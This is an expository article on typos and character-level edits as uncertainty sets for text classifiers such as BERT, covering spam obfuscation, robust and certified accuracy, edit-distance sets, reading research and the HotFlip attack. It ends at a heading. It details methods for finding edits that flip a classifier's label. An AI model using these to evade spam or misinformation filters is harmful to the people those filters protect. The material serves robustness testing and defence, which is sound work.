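# Character-level edits and typos as uncertainty sets for text classifiers

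## Text classifiers, worst-case accuracy and uncertainty sets

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or legitimate for an email, or positive or negative for a film review. Most modern classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples, and they work well on text that resembles those examples. But someone can often change the label by inserting, deleting or replacing one letter, or swapping two, in a word that readers still recognise.

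To test how well a classifier handles altered text, researchers first choose which alterations to allow, then check whether the classifier labels every altered version correctly. These versions form the *uncertainty set* of the original text. The term comes from robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics that looks for decisions that hold up in the worst case within a stated range.

### Disguised words in spam

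Spammers exploited the weakness long before neural networks took over the task. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, described the arms race of the early 2000s. Early spam had predictable subject lines, which simple filters caught. Filters then began to scan the body for words such as "viagra", and spammers responded by writing "v.ia.g.ra" or by putting HTML comments, which the mail program does not display, in the middle of a word. Some filters learned to strip the stray punctuation and count it as further evidence of spam. *A Suffix Tree Approach to Email Filtering* points out that a dotted drug name is a new word to a filter that scores a message word by word. Such a filter has little or no evidence from past mail for scoring it.

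A spam filter can learn any one disguised spelling from enough examples, but Lee and Ng argue in *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model* that words can be disguised in practically unlimited ways ("v1@gra", "vjaggra", "mort gage"), so no filter will see them all in time. They built a statistical model that predicts the intended word, and it recovered 796 of the 849 disguised words in a held-out sample of real spam.

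Misspellings became a problem again with neural networks. In 2017 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues trained a network to recognise words with scrambled inner letters. In 2018 Yonatan Belinkov and Yonatan Bisk measured how artificial and natural misspellings affect character-level translation systems, and Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues published HotFlip, a method that uses a classifier's gradients (the directions in which its error grows fastest) to pick the most damaging edits. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) studies how to defend against such edits.

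### One review, from string to label

The correct label for the review "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness" is positive. Swapping two letters to make "beuatiful" changes the prediction to negative, and so does deleting a letter to make "dwnbeat".

Most experiments in this field use BERT, a network that Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced in 2018. It turns a review into a label in four steps.

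1. A tokenizer cuts the string into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 subword tokens (whole common words, plus fragments from which it can assemble rarer ones) and puts a special classification marker in front.
2. The network looks up a vector for each token, 768 numbers long in the smaller of the two published versions. The vector is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its position, and one for which of two sentences it belongs to, since some tasks supply a pair.
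3. Twelve layers of computation mix the vectors, so that the vector at each position comes to depend on the whole review, left and right.
4. The network takes the final vector at the classification marker, call it $C$, and multiplies it by a small matrix $W$ with one row per label. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities, $p = \mathrm{softmax}(CW^{T})$, and the label with the highest probability wins.

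The classifier uses letters only in its first step, when it splits the text into tokens. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" look alike to a person, but they become different tokens with separately learned vectors, and the misspelling may well be split into several tokens.

Devlin and colleagues first trained BERT to predict hidden tokens in about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. To make a classifier, a user then *fine-tunes* the network by continuing its training on labelled examples. A two-label task adds only $W$, which has 1,536 parameters, to the roughly 110 million already in the network.

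Subword tokens are one of several possible inputs. A word-level classifier has an entry for every word in its vocabulary and maps everything else to a single stand-in token, usually written UNK for "unknown". A character-level classifier takes the letters one at a time. (There are also models that work on raw bytes or on images of the rendered text.) It seems natural to expect the finer inputs to cope better with typos, because most of the word survives a one-letter edit. Pruthi and colleagues found the opposite. They let an attacker choose the most harmful edit inside any longer word of a review, and then a second one, and measured the percentage of reviews that each classifier still got right:

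| Input to the classifier | No edit | One chosen edit | Two chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 79.2 | 58.6 | 40.2 |
| Words and characters | 80.5 | 56.6 | 35.6 |
| Characters | 70.3 | 32.6 | 14.0 |
| Subword tokens (BERT) | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |

They explain that finer inputs give the attacker more options. Against a word-level model, nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" becomes the same UNK, so the attacker can hide the word but do little else. Against a character or subword model, each misspelling is a distinct input, and the attacker can try them until one works. BERT differs from the other three models in far more than its input (the others are BiLSTMs, an older and smaller kind of network), so the cleanest comparison is among the BiLSTMs, where the gap between words and characters is already wide. The last column also has entries far below the 50% expected from random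 guessing on a two-label task. This is possible because the attacker picks the edits after seeing how the classifier responds, and so can deliberately turn right answers into wrong ones.

### The benchmarks

The same few test collections recur throughout. SST-2 consists of sentences and phrases from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. AG-News sorts news articles into four topics. GLUE is a suite of nine English tasks that includes SST-2. Its other tasks that matter here ask whether two sentences or questions mean the same (MRPC and QQP), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI and RTE), and whether a passage answers a question (QNLI). The tasks differ greatly in size. Devlin and colleagues list 392,000 training examples for MNLI and 2,500 for RTE. SST-2 also comes in two versions. Pruthi and colleagues trained on whole sentences, while the GLUE version also includes shorter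 phrases and is much larger. They give this as the reason their BERT starts a little below the published score.

### Training and testing against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts the network's numbers, written $\theta$, so that the average *loss* over the examples is small. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the network does on text $x$ with correct label $y$, and is typically $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on $x$ by the largest loss that an adversary could cause within an allowed set. They trace formulations of this type back through robust optimisation to the statistician Abraham Wald. With $U(x)$ for the uncertainty set of a text, the objective is

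$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in U(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation represents the attacker, who looks for the altered review $x'$ on which a given network has the highest loss. The outer minimisation represents the trainer, who chooses the network to make these worst-case losses small on average. The formulation is attractive because a small worst-case loss gives a guarantee. If the largest loss over $U(x)$ is below $\log 2$, about 0.69, the network gives the correct label more than half the probability on every text in the set, so no allowed edit can change its answer.

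Mądry and colleagues worked on images, where the adversary may shift every pixel by a small amount, and they could search for the worst image by taking many small steps along the gradient. Strings can't be changed in such small steps, since there is no text a tenth of the way from "beautiful" to "beuatiful", so the search for the worst $x'$ needs different methods.

The objective does not specify $U(x)$, and the meaning of the resulting accuracy depends on which set is used. The most obvious thing to choose is its size. In the experiments above, BERT classifies 45.8% of reviews correctly when the attacker may make one edit and 24.6% when the attacker may make two. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) allowed one typo in every word, and its attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 8.7% on SST-2. That paper fine-tuned its own copy of BERT, which starts from 93.8%, and used a different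 search, so the three figures are not directly comparable. A decline is still expected as the set grows, because adding texts to it cannot raise a classifier's worst-case accuracy.

The kinds of edit matter as much as their number. If a set allows only lowercase letters, accuracy on it doesn't measure how well a spam filter handles "v1@gra". A set can also be too broad. If some of its edits change what the text means, a changed label is no longer a mistake, but the objective still penalizes it. Pruthi and colleagues checked this for sentiment with human readers. Of 50 reviews whose edits had caused a misclassification, 48 kept their original sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews. The sample is small, but the result is reassuring for sentiment.

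Many robustness tests add typos at random instead of having an attacker choose them. This replaces the maximum in the objective with something closer to an average, and accuracy falls far less. Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, fine-tuned BERT on 24,000 SST-2 examples and then added simulated typing mistakes to the test reviews. Accuracy fell from 92.3% on clean text to 89.9, 87.5, 84.2 and 73.5% at typo rates of 5, 10, 20 and 40%. Random typos at the heaviest rate lowered accuracy by about 19 points, while a single well-chosen edit lowered it by more than 44 in the work of Pruthi and colleagues. The two groups trained different copies of BERT, but training differences are unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

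A random-typo test is still useful for someone who expects careless users but not hostile ones, and it is easier to run because the same test can be used for every model. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026), which compares two algorithms for training language models, applies the four edit types of Pruthi and colleagues to held-out text once and keeps the edited text fixed. The paper explicitly distinguishes this from an attack that is rerun against each model.

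### Standard, robust, attack and certified accuracy

Jones and colleagues set out the measures formally. Write $f(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives to text $x$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. *Standard accuracy* is the share of unaltered texts that the classifier gets right:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{std}} = \mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y].$$

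*Robust accuracy* is the share of texts that it gets right under every alteration in the set. One bad $x'$ is enough to lose the text:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{rob}} = \mathbb{E}\,\min_{x' \in U(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(x')=y].$$

Robust accuracy is the quantity everyone wants and can seldom compute. With one typo allowed in every word, Jones and colleagues put the average SST-2 review at about $10^{97}$ altered versions, which no one can run through a classifier one by one. Two substitutes are common. *Attack accuracy* is accuracy against one particular search procedure $a$, which returns a text $a(x)$ from the set:

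$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{attack}} = \mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}[f(a(x))=y].$$

*Certified accuracy* is the share of texts for which someone has a mathematical proof that the classifier is correct on the whole set.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 reviews and gets 92 right when they are unedited. An attack finds a harmful edit for 30 of those 92, leaving 62, so attack accuracy is 62%. A proof method shows that 41 of the 62 are safe under every allowed edit, so certified accuracy is 41%. The other 21 have neither a known harmful edit nor a proof of safety, so robust accuracy lies between 41% and 62%. If an exhaustive check found harmful edits for only 9 of the 21, robust accuracy would be 53%. The attack would have missed those 9, and the proof method would have failed to certify the other 12 even though they were safe.

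The bounds hold review by review, so they hold for the averages. A review with a proof is certainly robust, and a robust review survives any attack that stays inside the set:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{cert}} \;\le\; \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{rob}} \;\le\; \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{attack}}.$$

Robust accuracy is also never above standard accuracy if the uncertainty set includes the unaltered text, which it normally does. In the example, a more thorough attack could lower attack accuracy from 62% to 55% without any change in the classifier, and a tighter proof could likewise raise certified accuracy. A high attack accuracy may therefore result from either a robust classifier or a weak attack.

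The upper bound can be tight or loose, depending on the search. For a single edit, Pruthi and colleagues tried every allowed possibility, so their 45.8% for BERT is the robust accuracy on that small set. For two edits, they kept the most damaging first edit and searched only for a second, so 24.6% is an upper bound. Jones and colleagues could measure the gap for one of their own systems, which collapses most typos before classification, leaving few enough distinct inputs to check them all. On SST-2, its attack accuracy was 82.1% and its robust accuracy 80.7%. There is no reason to expect such a small gap for an ordinary BERT, where the search covers a tiny fraction of the set.

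Many papers instead report an *attack success rate*, the share of correctly classified texts that the attack causes the classifier to misclassify. In the invented example it is 30 out of 92, or 33%. For the BERT model in Jones and colleagues, whose accuracy falls from 93.8% to 8.7%, it is about 91%. The rate does not reflect how accurate the classifier was before the attack, so a program that answers "positive" to everything has an attack success rate of zero.

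Small accuracy losses can also be misleading with random typos. The smallest model that Tang and colleagues tested, which works on images of rendered text, loses under two points on SST-2 at the 40% typo rate, but it starts from 62.7%. On MNLI, where guessing among three labels would give about 33%, its accuracy goes from 36.4% to 36.0%. Tang and colleagues warn against treating such a small change in a model so close to chance as useful robustness.

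## Which edits count: operations, budgets and excluded characters

An uncertainty set for typos specifies which operations the attacker may use, how many edits are allowed, and which characters and positions are off limits. Published studies differ on all of these.

### The operations

An *insertion* adds a character to a word, a *deletion* removes one, a *substitution* replaces one with another, and an *adjacent swap* exchanges two neighbours. Some studies also use a *QWERTY-neighbour substitution*, where the new letter must be next to the old one on the keyboard, as when someone hits the wrong key. This restriction leaves at most about six candidates for each letter, compared with 25 for an unrestricted substitution.

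Pruthi and colleagues measured the harm from each operation separately. They let an attacker make the most damaging single edit of one type and recorded BERT's accuracy on film reviews, which is 90.3% without edits. The third column below counts the different strings that each operation can make from "movie" with the first and last letters fixed.

| Operation | Example from "movie" | Possible results | BERT accuracy after one chosen edit (%) |
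|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent swap | mvoie | 2 | 64.1 |
| Deletion | mvie | 3 | 59.2 |
| QWERTY-neighbour substitution | mocie | about 12 | 54.3 |
| Insertion | moviie | 101 | 46.2 |

The more possible edits an operation allows, the more it lowers accuracy. Pruthi and colleagues say this is why insertions and keyboard slips do more harm than swaps and deletions. With all four operations available, accuracy is 45.8%, almost the same as with insertions alone.

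### Counting edits with the Levenshtein distance

A budget requires a way to count edits. The usual measure is the *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. "Hello" is at distance 1 from "Helo", "Hallo" and "Helloo", and at distance 2 from "Haloo".

The distance has a recursive definition that compares two strings from the left. Write $s_1$ for the first character of a string $s$, $s_{2:}$ for everything after it, and $|s|$ for its length. Then

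$$d(s,t)=\begin{cases}|s| & \text{if } t \text{ is empty,}\\ |t| & \text{if } s \text{ is empty,}\\ d(s_{2:},t_{2:}) & \text{if } s_1=t_1,\\ 1+\min\{\,d(s_{2:},t_{2:}),\; d(s_{2:},t),\; d(s,t_{2:})\,\} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the first characters match, no edit is needed. If they differ, one edit is needed, and the three terms in the minimum correspond to replacing $s_1$, deleting it, and inserting $t_1$ in front of it.

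Take "form" and "from". The two f's match, which leaves "orm" and "rom", and their first letters differ. There are three ways to continue:

- Replace o with r. This leaves "rm" and "om", which are one substitution apart.
- Delete the o. This leaves "rm" and "rom", which are one insertion apart.
- Insert an r. This leaves "orm" and "om", which are one deletion apart.

Each route takes two edits, so the distance is 2, even though a typist would call it one slip. The same holds for every swap of two different letters, because no single edit can produce a swap. A swap changes two positions and keeps the word's length, whereas a substitution changes one position and an insertion or deletion changes the length.

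The *Damerau* variant of the distance counts a swap of two adjacent characters as one edit. When the first two characters of $s$ are those of $t$ in reverse order, the minimum gains a fourth option, which is one plus the distance between the strings that remain from the third character of each. Under this variant, "form" and "from" are at distance 1.

How a study counts edits affects which typos its results cover. Jones and colleagues include swaps of adjacent letters among their "edit distance one" typos, following Damerau's way of counting. Other studies use Levenshtein distance, which counts a swap as two edits. A classifier proved correct for every single Levenshtein edit may therefore still fail on "beuatiful", and only a proof that covers two edits is certain to include it.

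### Three kinds of set

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, put the budget on the text as a whole. Their set is the *edit ball*, which contains every string over a chosen alphabet within Levenshtein distance $k$ of the original:

$$U_k(x)=\{x' : d(x,x')\le k\}.$$

This definition does not refer to words, so the attacker may edit a first letter, delete a space or add a full stop, as long as the alphabet contains the character. The alphabet for each dataset is the set of characters that occur in it.

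They also describe a way to list the ball. It puts a marker in every gap of the text, including both ends, so that "Hello" becomes "_H_e_l_l_o_", then replaces any one position with a character or a marker and removes all the markers. Replacing a marker with a letter inserts that letter, replacing a letter with a marker deletes it, and replacing a letter with another letter is a substitution. A text of $n$ characters has $2n+1$ positions, so with $q$ characters in the alphabet one edit leads to at most $(q+1)(2n+1)$ texts. The true number is a little smaller because different edits can give the same text, as when deleting either l from "Hello" gives "Helo". Repeating the step $k$ times produces the ball of radius $k$, whose size grows exponentially with $k$.

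Pruthi and colleagues work with words instead. Their attacker edits one word of the review, or two, and makes one typo in each.

The third kind of set, from Jones and colleagues, has no limit on the number of edited words. Split the text $x$ into words $x_1,\dots,x_L$ and let $B(x_i)$ be the set containing the word $x_i$ and all its allowed typos. The *per-word typo set* contains every combination:

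$$B(x)=B(x_1)\times B(x_2)\times\cdots\times B(x_L).$$

One paper uses the review "the movie was miserable" as its example. The attacker may make at most one edit per word, which can be inserting, deleting or substituting a lowercase letter or swapping two adjacent letters, as long as the word's first and last letters stay the same. "Thae mvie wis misreable" is in the set, but "th movie as miserable" is not, because "the" has lost its last letter and "was" its first. The paper gives the size of the set as 431,842,320, which a short calculation reproduces.

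Suppose a word has $n$ interior letters, meaning letters other than the first and last. Any of 26 letters can be inserted in any of $n+1$ gaps, which gives $26n+26$ insertions. Doubling a letter gives the same string whether the copy goes before or after the original, so $n$ of these are repeats and $25n+26$ distinct strings remain. There are also $n$ deletions, $25n$ substitutions and $n-1$ swaps. The attacker may leave the word alone, so the unedited word counts too, and the total is $52n+26$.

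| Word | Interior letters | Insertions | Deletions | Substitutions | Swaps | Unedited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 51 | 1 | 25 | 0 | 1 | 78 |
| movie | 3 | 101 | 3 | 75 | 2 | 1 | 182 |
| was | 1 | 51 | 1 | 25 | 0 | 1 | 78 |
| miserable | 7 | 201 | 7 | 175 | 6 | 1 | 390 |

The attacker chooses each word independently, so the totals multiply: $78\times182\times78\times390=431{,}842{,}320$. (The formula needs at least one interior letter, and a doubled letter inside a word, as in "good", lowers the count slightly.)

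If the attacker may use these typos in at most one word of the same review, the set contains 725 texts. Raising the budget to two words increases that to 164,843. Both sets would be smaller under the rules that Pruthi and colleagues applied, which leave "the" and "was" unchanged. With an alphabet of the 26 lowercase letters and the space, the edit ball around this 23-character review contains 1,247 texts for at most one edit and fewer than 1.9 million for at most two.

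Jones and colleagues report that an SST-2 review has on average about 5 million versions if the attacker may edit two words, compared with the $10^{97}$ mentioned earlier if the attacker may edit all of them. The longest reviews dominate the second average, because the number of versions grows exponentially with length. A review of 43 five-letter words has about $10^{97}$ versions, and most SST-2 reviews are much shorter.

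A larger set is not always harder for a classifier. The one-edit ball around "the movie was miserable" contains "he movie was miserable", which is missing from the per-word set of 431 million texts, and the per-word set contains texts with four typos, which are missing from the one-edit ball. High accuracy on one set therefore does not guarantee high accuracy on the other. Jones and colleagues also found that allowing more edited words can stop lowering robust accuracy after the first few. They tested one of their own defended systems, which collapses most typos before classification, at every budget of edited words. Its robust accuracy reached its lowest value at four words, and larger budgets did not lower it further. An undefended classifier may behave differently.

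A fixed budget also lets an attacker change a larger share of a short text than of a long one. Abad Rocamora and colleagues give their attacker up to 10 edits on most datasets but 20 on AG-News, where the texts are much longer. Ten edits would change almost a tenth of an average SST-2 sentence, which has about 106 characters.

### Free reordering of interior letters

A fourth kind of set allows the attacker to shuffle the interior letters of every word in any order, but not to add, remove or replace letters. Jones and colleagues give "peabreuottin" as an allowed version of "perturbation", and "repturbation" as a forbidden one because it changes the first letter.

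The number of ways to reorder a word's interior letters grows quickly with its length. "The" and "was" have one interior letter each and cannot change, "movie" has 6 orderings and "miserable" has 5,040, so the whole review has 30,240 versions. "Perturbation" has 907,200 orderings but only 545 single typos. In tests by Jones and colleagues, a search over reorderings lowered BERT's average accuracy on six GLUE tasks from 86.2% to 15.7%, and a search over one typo per word lowered it to 6.6%. Both searches tried only a few options per word, so these figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and a better search could change which is lower.

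Reordering interior letters can make two real words indistinguishable. "Form" and "from" have the same first letter, last letter and interior letters, as do "salt" and "slat", and "except" and "expect". Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, counted such words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. Of about 1.09 million distinct words, 1,372 (roughly 0.12%) share their first, last and interior letters with another word. When they hid each of these words in its sentence, BERT scored the right word above the words it could be confused with in 96.58% of 2.55 million sentences.

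The second result matters more than the first because words such as "from" and "there" are so common that a tiny share of the vocabulary affects millions of sentences. BERT also received the rest of each sentence spelled correctly, but an attacker who may scramble every word would scramble that context too. Still, both results suggest that reordering interior letters seldom destroys the information a reader needs.

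### The restricted typo rules

Most of the limits that distinguish these sets concern what the attacker may not edit. The two word-based studies share some of these limits but not others.

| Limit | Pruthi and colleagues | Jones and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First and last letters of a word stay the same | yes | yes |
| At most one typo in a word | yes | yes |
| Lowercase English letters only | yes | yes |
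| No edits to words under four letters | yes | no |
| No edits to stopwords (very common words such as "the") | yes | no |
| Substitutions only by keyboard neighbours | yes | no |
| Words the attacker may edit | one or two | all |

Abad Rocamora and colleagues attribute the rule on short words to both studies, but Jones and colleagues don't follow it, since their own example of an allowed text contains "thae" and "wis". They define a word as anything between spaces, so under these rules the attacker cannot split a word or join two words.

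These limits exclude many of the disguises spammers used. Among those quoted earlier from work on spam filters, "v1@gra" uses a digit and a symbol, "v.ia.g.ra" uses punctuation and "mort gage" uses a space. Even "vjaggra", which has only lowercase letters and keeps its first and last, needs two edits in one word, a substitution and an insertion. The per-word set therefore excludes all four, but an edit ball of radius 3 contains them if its alphabet includes the necessary characters, and "mort gage" needs only radius 1. Abad Rocamora and colleagues call the restrictions unrealistic for this reason, and defences that rely on these restrictions perform badly when an attacker ignores them.

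### What reading research supports

The case for keeping the first and last letters unchanged comes from psychology. Pruthi and colleagues and Jones and colleagues both cite Graham Rawlinson's 1976 doctoral thesis at Nottingham University and a web page by Matt Davis of Cambridge.

The web page is a response to a chain message that circulated online in scrambled spelling. According to the message, research at Cambridge University had shown that the order of the letters in a word does not matter as long as the first and last are in the right place. Davis and Norris traced the idea to Rawlinson's thesis, which found that randomising the middle letters of words had little effect on readers. By Rawlinson's own account, journal reviewers rejected the papers in which he tried to publish the main findings.

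Davis concludes that the message is partly true but false as a whole. He reports that reordering interior letters slows reading by 11%, though people often fail to notice the misspellings, and that replacing letters or moving the outer ones slows it more. Davis and Norris also point out that some scrambled text is hard to read even though every first and last letter stays in place. "Peabreuottin" is probably an example.

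An eye-tracking experiment that Keith Rayner and colleagues published in 2006 gives more detailed evidence. They showed people sentences in which some words had two neighbouring letters swapped, at the start, in the middle or at the end. For instance, "The boy could not solve the problem so he asked for help" became "The boy cuold not slove the probelm so he aksed for help". *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network* (Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues, 2016) reproduces the results. A fixation is a pause of the eye on one spot, and a regression is a jump back to earlier text.

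| Position of the swapped letters | Fixations per sentence | Regressions (%) | Average fixation (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | 15.0 | 236 |
| Middle of the word | 11.4 | 17.6 | 244 |
| End of the word | 12.6 | 17.5 | 246 |
| Start of the word | 13.0 | 21.5 | 259 |

These numbers support the rule about the first letter better than the rule about the last. Swaps at the start of a word impair reading on every measure. Pagán, Blythe and Liversedge describe this pattern as the common finding for adults and ask whether it also holds for children. Swaps at the end cause some extra fixations compared with swaps in the middle, but fixation length and the share of regressions barely differ.

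The experiment tested only swaps, while the typo sets also allow insertions, deletions and substitutions. Some evidence on these comes from *masked priming*, in which people see a string for about 60 milliseconds, too briefly to notice it, and then decide whether a second string is an English word. If the first string helps them answer faster, they must have processed it as something close to the word. Sakaguchi and colleagues list studies in which "gadren" helps with "garden" as much as the correct spelling does, "blck" helps with "black", and "juastice" helps with "justice". Man, Parker and Taylor, in *Flexible letter-position coding in Chinese-English L2 bilinguals*, cite the established result that the swap "jugde" helps with "judge" more than "jufbe", which substitutes two letters. The support from reading research is therefore strongest for swaps, weaker for insertions and deletions,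 and weakest for substitutions, which make up almost half of the typos that Jones and colleagues allow in a long word.

The per-word set also allows a typo in every word, whereas Rayner's example sentence has a swap in 4 of its 12 words. Jones and colleagues give examples such as "the moviie waas misreable" to show that heavily edited text can stay readable, but did not test this on human readers.

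### Edits that change the right answer

The objective in the previous section requires every text in $U(x)$ to have the same correct label as $x$, and readability is only a proxy for this.

Pruthi and colleagues assume that one or two edits never change the correct label in sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection. They checked this with human readers only for sentiment, where 48 of 50 attacked reviews kept their sentiment. With a sample this small, the true share of attacked reviews whose sentiment changes could be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%. The check also used classifiers that were easy to fool. As classifiers improve, harmless edits should stop working first, so edits that do change the meaning should make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

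A single-character edit can change a text's meaning by turning one word into another. In the edit ball, one substitution turns "this film is not good" into "this film is now good". The restricted rules exclude this edit because it changes the last letter of a three-letter word, but they allow others. Jones and colleagues allow any letter to replace an interior one, so "a loving effort" can become "a losing effort". The keyboard rule of Pruthi and colleagues excludes that edit because v and s are not neighbours, but their rules allow "friend" to become "fiend" by a deletion and "united" to become "untied" by a swap. Sakaguchi and colleagues give "place" and "pace" as another pair one deletion apart. They also note that "mss" could come from "mess", "mass" or "miss", so the reader has to guess the word from its context.

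These cases limit the robust accuracy that any classifier can reach. "This film is not good" and "this film is now good" have opposite labels, and each lies in the other's one-edit ball. A classifier is robust on the first only if it labels both negative, and on the second only if it labels both positive, so it can't be robust on both. If a test set contains many such pairs, even a classifier that labels every sentence correctly has robust accuracy below 100%, and a researcher who doesn't know how many there are can't tell how much of the shortfall is due to the classifier.

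How often an attack changes a text's meaning depends heavily on the task. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, examined 80 successful attacks on classifiers that detect misinformation, taking the 20 highest-scoring ones from each of four tasks. The text kept its meaning in 82.5% of them. The meaning changed in 8 of the 20 attacks for rumour detection, 5 of 20 for fact checking, 1 of 20 for partisan news detection and none for propaganda detection. One fact-checking attack made a true claim false by changing the release year of *Hannah and Her Sisters* from 1986 to 1987. Their attack replaces whole words and is not limited to typos, so these percentages do not carry over to character edits. But changing "1986" to "1987" takes a single character substitution, so it belongs to any edit ball whose alphabet includes digits.

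That example also gives a reason for the lowercase-only rule that its users do not mention. A reader can usually tell from the rest of a word what a changed letter should have been, but the other digits in a year or a price don't show that one has been changed.

### How the sets compare with real typos

In 1964, Frederick Damerau found that about 80% of the misspellings he studied contained exactly one insertion, deletion, substitution or adjacent swap. An uncertainty set that allows one of these four edits per word, counting a swap as a single edit, therefore matches real errors fairly well.

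The rules about position match real typos less well. "Teh" for "the" is one of the most familiar typos in English, but both restricted sets exclude it because the swap moves the last letter. They also exclude "adn" for "and", "hte" for "the", and space-bar errors such as "ofthe". Jones and colleagues do allow "tqhe", which hardly anyone would type.

Keyboard models are meant to resemble natural errors more closely by allowing only substitutions that a slipping finger could cause. But people also misspell words because they don't know the spelling, as in "definately", where the a is far from the i on a keyboard. In the 2018 translation study mentioned earlier, Belinkov and Bisk instead took natural errors from collections of corrected text, including Wikipedia's edit history, and put them into their test sentences.

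An uncertainty set also doesn't account for how often each typo occurs. "Recieve" and "reqceive" are both one typo away from "receive", and a classifier that fails on either is counted as wrong on that example, although the first is common in real text and the second almost never appears. Testing on a corpus of real errors does account for frequency, but frequency is of little use against a spammer, who will choose "reqceive" if it works.

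## How the worst edit in the set is found

An uncertainty set defines which edits are allowed, but not which one does the most harm. To measure attack accuracy, a researcher needs a method for finding a harmful edit in the set. Researchers call this method an *attack*, although they mostly run it on their own copy of a classifier with public test data, as a stress test.

### Why checking every text fails after one edit

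The simplest method is to classify every text in the set and record the worst result. With an alphabet of the 26 lowercase letters and the space, the counting formula in the previous section gives at most 5,964 one-edit versions of an average SST-2 sentence of 106 characters. The table shows rough counts for larger edit balls and the time it would take to classify them at 1,000 texts a second.

| Edits allowed | Texts to check | Time for one sentence |
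|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 6 seconds |
| 2 | 18 million | 5 hours |
| 3 | 36 billion | 14 months |
| 10 | $10^{31}$ | $10^{21}$ years |

Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a proof that finding the worst text is NP-hard even for convex classifiers, which are mathematically simple. No known method therefore finds it in polynomial time in every case. Attacks with larger budgets examine only a small part of the set and may miss the worst text.

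### Why gradients do not apply directly to characters

Attacks on images follow the gradient in small steps, which is impossible in text. Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers* that the derivative with respect to a token therefore describes a change that cannot be made to text.

Another obstacle with BERT is that its tokenizer turns letters into tokens by a fixed lookup, which has no derivative, so the gradient reaches the token vectors but not the letters.

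Some attacks move the token vectors along the gradient and then pick the nearest real token, but this can only swap one vocabulary entry for another. Fursov and colleagues fine-tune a language model to rewrite the text, and use another network to approximate the edit distance so that the whole procedure has a gradient. Their rewrites change whole words and can reverse the meaning, as when "flat, misguided comedy" became "witty and misguide good comedy". Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried a gradient method for character edits, but it did worse than the search described below.

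### HotFlip: estimating the effect of a character flip

Gradients are still useful for ranking edits, provided that the classifier reads characters. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, represent each character as a *one-hot vector*, which has one entry per character of the alphabet, equal to 1 for the character that is present and 0 for all others. Replacing $a$ with $b$ lowers the entry for $a$ from 1 to 0 and raises the entry for $b$ from 0 to 1. If $x_{ij}$ is the vector for the $j$-th character of the $i$-th word, the loss changes by approximately

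$$L(x')-L(x)\;\approx\;\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ij}^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ij}^{(a)}}.$$

Suppose the derivative of the loss at the last letter of "mood" is −0.2 in the entry for "d" and 1.1 in the entry for "P". The estimated increase in loss from writing "mooP" is then 1.1 − (−0.2) = 1.3. One forward and one backward pass through the network gives every derivative, so the attacker can rank all possible flips without classifying any altered text.

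The formula is a first-order approximation, which is accurate for tiny changes, but a flip changes two entries by a full unit each. The flip with the highest estimate may therefore not be the most harmful one.

HotFlip treats an insertion as a series of flips. Inserting an x to turn "talk" into "taxlk" changes the third character from l to x, the fourth from k to l, and the empty fifth position to k. The estimate adds up the three differences. A deletion works the same way, with the later letters moving left. Because longer series add up more terms, the method divides each estimate by $\sqrt{2N}$, where $N$ is the number of flips and $\sqrt{2N}$ is the length of the vector that represents the whole change.

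To choose several edits, Ebrahimi and colleagues use a *beam search*. At each step it keeps the $b$ most promising edited texts, computes the gradient for each, and extends them by one edit. With $r$ edits this takes about $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Computing the exact loss of every flip would take about $brL|V|$ forward passes, where $L$ here is the length of the text and $|V|$ the size of the alphabet. With five edits, a beam of 10, 106 characters and an alphabet of 27, the beam search takes about 50 forward and 50 backward passes, compared with about 143,000 forward passes for the exact computation.

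HotFlip was tested on a character-level network trained on AG-News that misclassified 8.27% of unaltered articles. Using flips alone, HotFlip succeeded on 98.16% of the articles that the network had classified correctly. Changing "mood" to "mooP" moved a sentence about the 100th birthday of the Soweto township from the World category to Science/Technology. When the attacker could also insert and delete characters, the search changed 4.18% of the characters on average.

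Human readers coped much better. On 600 articles, half of them altered, their median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean texts and 85.71% on the altered ones. Ebrahimi and colleagues had excluded edits that produce another word in the vocabulary, which probably helped keep this gap small.

HotFlip's character flips require a network that takes characters as input. HotFlip's formula ranks replacements of whole tokens when it is applied to a BERT classifier, so it does not find typos.

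### DeepWordBug and TextBugger: choosing the words first

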